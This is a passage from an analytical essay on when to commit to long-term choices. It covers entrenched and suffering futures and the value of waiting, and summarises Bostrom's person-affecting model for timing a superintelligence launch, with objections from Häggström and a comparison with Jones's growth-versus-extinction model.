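In the settlement example, entrenchment left humanity with a future half as good as the best one, which is still far better than extinction. Some futures, however, would be worse than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one in which people use all the solar system's resources to support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain.

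The essay argues that there may be no limit to how bad such a future could be. In its example, a technology would either end this civilisation painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as many suffering beings are ten times as bad, we should use it only if the painless end is more than 90% likely. The value of good futures, in contrast, might have a limit. Many people feel that a wonderful society of a hundred billion people already has much of the value that any future could have.

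If bad futures can be much worse than good futures are good, entrenchment is harder to justify. The table shows the probability of entrenchment above which the interim settlement is worse than no settlement, for different values of the entrenched future. These figures apply if entrenchment happens at the start.

| Value of the entrenched future (illustrative) | Largest acceptable chance of entrenchment |
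|---|---|
| 0.7 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 19% |
| −1 | 9% |
| −10 | 1.7% |

An institution that merely preserved today's values could be worth a considerable risk, while one that a sadistic dictator might take over would need far stronger safeguards. So people designing a settlement should probably pay more attention to who could take control of it than to the exact values in its first draft.

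Waiting before taking a step is also more valuable when the step might create a negative future. Suppose a civilisation could fill the galaxy with digital minds. It is 90% sure that they would be happy, which would be worth 1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they would suffer terribly, which would be worth −5. Creating them now has an expected value of 0.4. If the civilisation could find out first, and leave the galaxy empty if the minds would suffer, the expected value would be 0.9. It should therefore accept up to a 56% chance of extinction to find out. If the 10% risk were instead that the minds would feel nothing, which would be worth 0, finding out would be worthless because creating them could do no harm.

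In this example, waiting helps only by avoiding the bad result. Pindyck finds a similar pattern in his pollution model, where the net benefit of waiting depends only on the regret that society avoids if the policy turns out to be unnecessary. When he widens the range of possible damage without changing its average, from $10 or $30 a ton to zero or $40, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. To decide whether to wait, a civilisation therefore needs to know how bad a commitment could turn out to be and whether deliberation could reveal the problem in time, as well as how it expects the commitment to turn out on average.

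The option to reverse a commitment is useful only if those in power would use it. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a dictator who suspected that moral arguments might change his mind could arrange never to hear them. So a future can be technically reversible and still never change, because the people who would want to reverse it lack the power.

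## How much delay is justified if only people alive today count

Almost everyone alive today would die during a century of deliberation, even if no catastrophe happened. The calculations so far have treated that outcome as nearly harmless. This makes sense on an impersonal view, which counts all possible future lives, because those deaths are a small loss next to the whole future. But if we count only people who already exist, as a person-affecting view does, a delay that outlasts them loses nearly everything.

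*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a working paper, presents the most detailed recent timing model based on the person-affecting view. It models when to launch a superintelligent AI system that might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. The model covers the safety of the launch, not the quality of anyone's values, and Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work. His 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed took the impersonal view, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

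### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

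If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom told one reader that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this calculation. The calculation compares two life expectancies and leaves out other things that matter, including the option of waiting and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have.

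### Choosing a launch date

In the timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. These rates are 1/40 (2.5%) and 1/1,400. The launch risk p(t) falls at a rate r as safety research progresses. A launch at time t then gives the average person an expected

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t))/m₁

further years of life. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

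p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. This is the earlier rule for a hazard that commitment only partly removes, with a person's own death in place of an existential catastrophe.

If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the limit p* in Bostrom's example is about 19%. With the same rate of progress and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gave a limit of about 1%. The limits differ because a person's annual risk of death is 25 times that background hazard. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, humanity should wait about 39 years in Binder's example and 9.4 years in Bostrom's. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate.

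The table gives some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast, as with the learning rate for values. If the risk starts at 50% and progress is 1% a year, the chance of success rises only from 50% to 50.5% in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. If progress is 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year. The best wait is longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow. For instance, if the risk starts at 99% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years.

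One reader who programmed the model reported a small error in the full table, probably in the entry for a 95% starting risk and progress of 1% a year. The table posted with version 1.0 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31.4 years. A later version may correct this, and the mistake doesn't affect his argument.

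The constant death rate matters more. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the model, 2.5% die every year from the start. Both figures are compatible with an average of about 40 years left, because real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age. But the constant rate makes short delays look much deadlier than they would be. If the rate stayed at 0.75%, the best wait for a 50% risk falling by 10% a year would be about 20 years instead of nine. The right figure is somewhere in between, since death rates among the people now alive will rise as they age.

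### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then allows for people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, instead of 35 times as much, so people have less reason to risk their lives for it.

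He also considers the possibility that life would be twice as good after a successful launch, and that people value extra years less the more they already have. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Starting risk and yearly progress | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 1% a year | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
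| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, falling 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

When safety progress is slow, the discount rate can change the answer by decades. At 10% a year or faster, it hardly matters.

A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be after a successful launch. Once that benefit is very large, increasing it further barely affects the decision, for the same reason that the stopping rule for values doesn't depend on the size of the future.

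Discounting can justify either a longer or a shorter delay. If life after the launch would be longer but no better than now, impatient people should wait longer because they care little about the distant years they would gain. If it would be much better, they should launch sooner because they want the improvement soon.

None of these adjustments leads to a launch that most people would call safe. With all of them in place, and assuming a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best plan is to launch when there is still about a 21% chance that everyone will die.

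### Pausing just before deployment

Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available. Research then reduces the launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. A 1.3-year pause removes a little under half of the risk, so a system that started at 50% would still have a 26% chance of killing everyone.

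Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half of this advice is riskier than the second. Suppose AGI is ten years away and research reduces a 50% risk by 5% a year in the meantime. After a further pause of 1.3 years, people would launch at a risk of about 16%. If they could build AGI immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. They would accept an extra ten percentage points of risk to everyone to save those who would otherwise die during the ten years.

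The model also assumes that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if AGI arrived ten years early. Researchers who had spent less time on earlier systems might make less use of AGI.

People may not know how dangerous their system is. In another version of the model, the risk is equally likely to start at any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a test each time they have reduced it by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If AGI is already available, the best plan without tests is to launch after 3.9 years, with an average risk of 22.9%. Tests help only if the people in charge act on the results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The average wait then rises to about five years, and the average risk falls to 20.6%.

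Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, push development into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He says any such lead is currently only a few months.

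### Different people, different dates

The old and the young have conflicting interests in how long to wait, which the average of 40 years doesn't show. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years.

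Bostrom adds that people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The best date is therefore probably earlier on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. It is probably later if people gain little from living much beyond 70, because old people would then have little to gain from a launch, while young people could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects the view that these extra years are worth little. He thinks people undervalue them mainly when they imagine spending them in poor health, which successful AI would prevent.

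People also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might accept an earlier one for her sake, so Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a case for recklessness that he can disown. He calls Bostrom's statement that his paper covers only the person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics of the conclusions that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

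When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying separately. That approach is reasonable, but a reader who takes only the surgery comparison from the paper could easily miss how much its conclusions depend on counting only people alive today.

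Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and he himself cares about future generations. Counting only existing people does not exclude such wishes, because existing people have them. Bostrom agrees that people have these wishes but would deal with them in the impersonal analysis. It is unclear how strong the wishes are. A reader who defended the paper cited a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

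Even modest concern for future people would justify a much longer delay. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Such a modest sacrifice could double the wait because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

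Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When a reader raised a related point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the risks can still help them decide. The comparison is weaker for AI because launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, not only the people who chose to do it.

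Several readers thought the paper gave too little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider a scenario in which death rates fall to the post-launch level once AGI is available but before anyone deploys it. In that scenario, if AGI is available now and the risk starts at 80%, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to about 34 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and his main results assume it won't happen. By the simple formula, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from nine years to about 17. In his replies, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

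The model also treats death as the worst result, but some readers worried about a world where a few people control superintelligence and mistreat everyone else forever. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The model would eventually lead to a launch, even though new people keep being born. One reader suspected otherwise, because each new population would again want to wait. But the rule sets a level of risk, not a length of time, and research brings the risk closer to that level every year. Each new population would therefore want a shorter wait than the last. Bostrom concedes that delays could still repeat for political reasons, for example if the decision always belonged to people who were neither old nor sick.

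### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner wants to maximise total well-being, and the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

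A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and both stop when the planner switches it off. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Two possible measures of a year's well-being are 6 + ln(c) and 7 − 1/c. Both equal 6 today, and a small increase in consumption from today's level raises both by about the same amount.

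On the first measure, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. On the second, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4.4%. Well-being on the second measure cannot exceed 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a total risk above 14%.

Jones also finds that the planner should accept much greater total risk if AI reduces death rates as well. People who already have nearly everything they want to buy may still want to live longer. Bostrom's results therefore depend far more on the promise of much longer lives than on the promise of wealth.

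### Applying the model to moral deliberation

We can adapt Bostrom's model by replacing launch risk with the moral shortfall. Suppose, for illustration, that people gain 1,400-year lives only when humanity commits to a set of values. A year of life is worth 0.5 before commitment and V(t) afterwards, and V starts at 50%. At a learning rate of 1% a year, committing immediately would be best for people now alive, while at 10% a year it would be best to deliberate for about nine years. However fast people learned, waiting more than about 28 years would be worse for those now alive than committing at once, which rules out a long reflection of even a century.

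Humanity could cure diseases before settling its values. If medicine first extended lives to 1,400 years, the best length of deliberation would rise from zero to about 270 years, assuming a learning rate of 1% and ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Mortality is therefore a reason to shorten moral deliberation only to the extent that people must commit to their values before they can have the medicine.

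The two problems also differ in who bears the loss. A failed launch kills people alive today, but those same people might live very well under mistaken values. If humanity filled distant galaxies with suffering digital minds, for example, the victims would be beings who don't exist yet. The loss from mistaken values could therefore be much smaller on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one. If mistaken values would take away only 5% of what existing people could have, waiting more than about two years for life-extending medicine would leave them worse off, however much humanity learned.

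A short pause just before commitment could still be worthwhile if powerful AI produced a burst of moral progress like the one Bostrom expects in safety. But it would be harder to know when to end the pause, because nobody can measure a moral shortfall the way researchers can test an AI system for danger.

Using this model to decide how long to deliberate also assumes an answer to one of the questions people would be deliberating about, whether future people count. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view could be one party in a "moral parliament", in which rival moral views bargain. Such a parliament might agree to develop life-extending medicine quickly and postpone settling distant galaxies. Existing people would get most of what they stand to gain, and future people would lose very little from the delay. The bargain would work only if people could develop the medicine without first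 launching an AI system that might kill everyone or fix humanity's values permanently.
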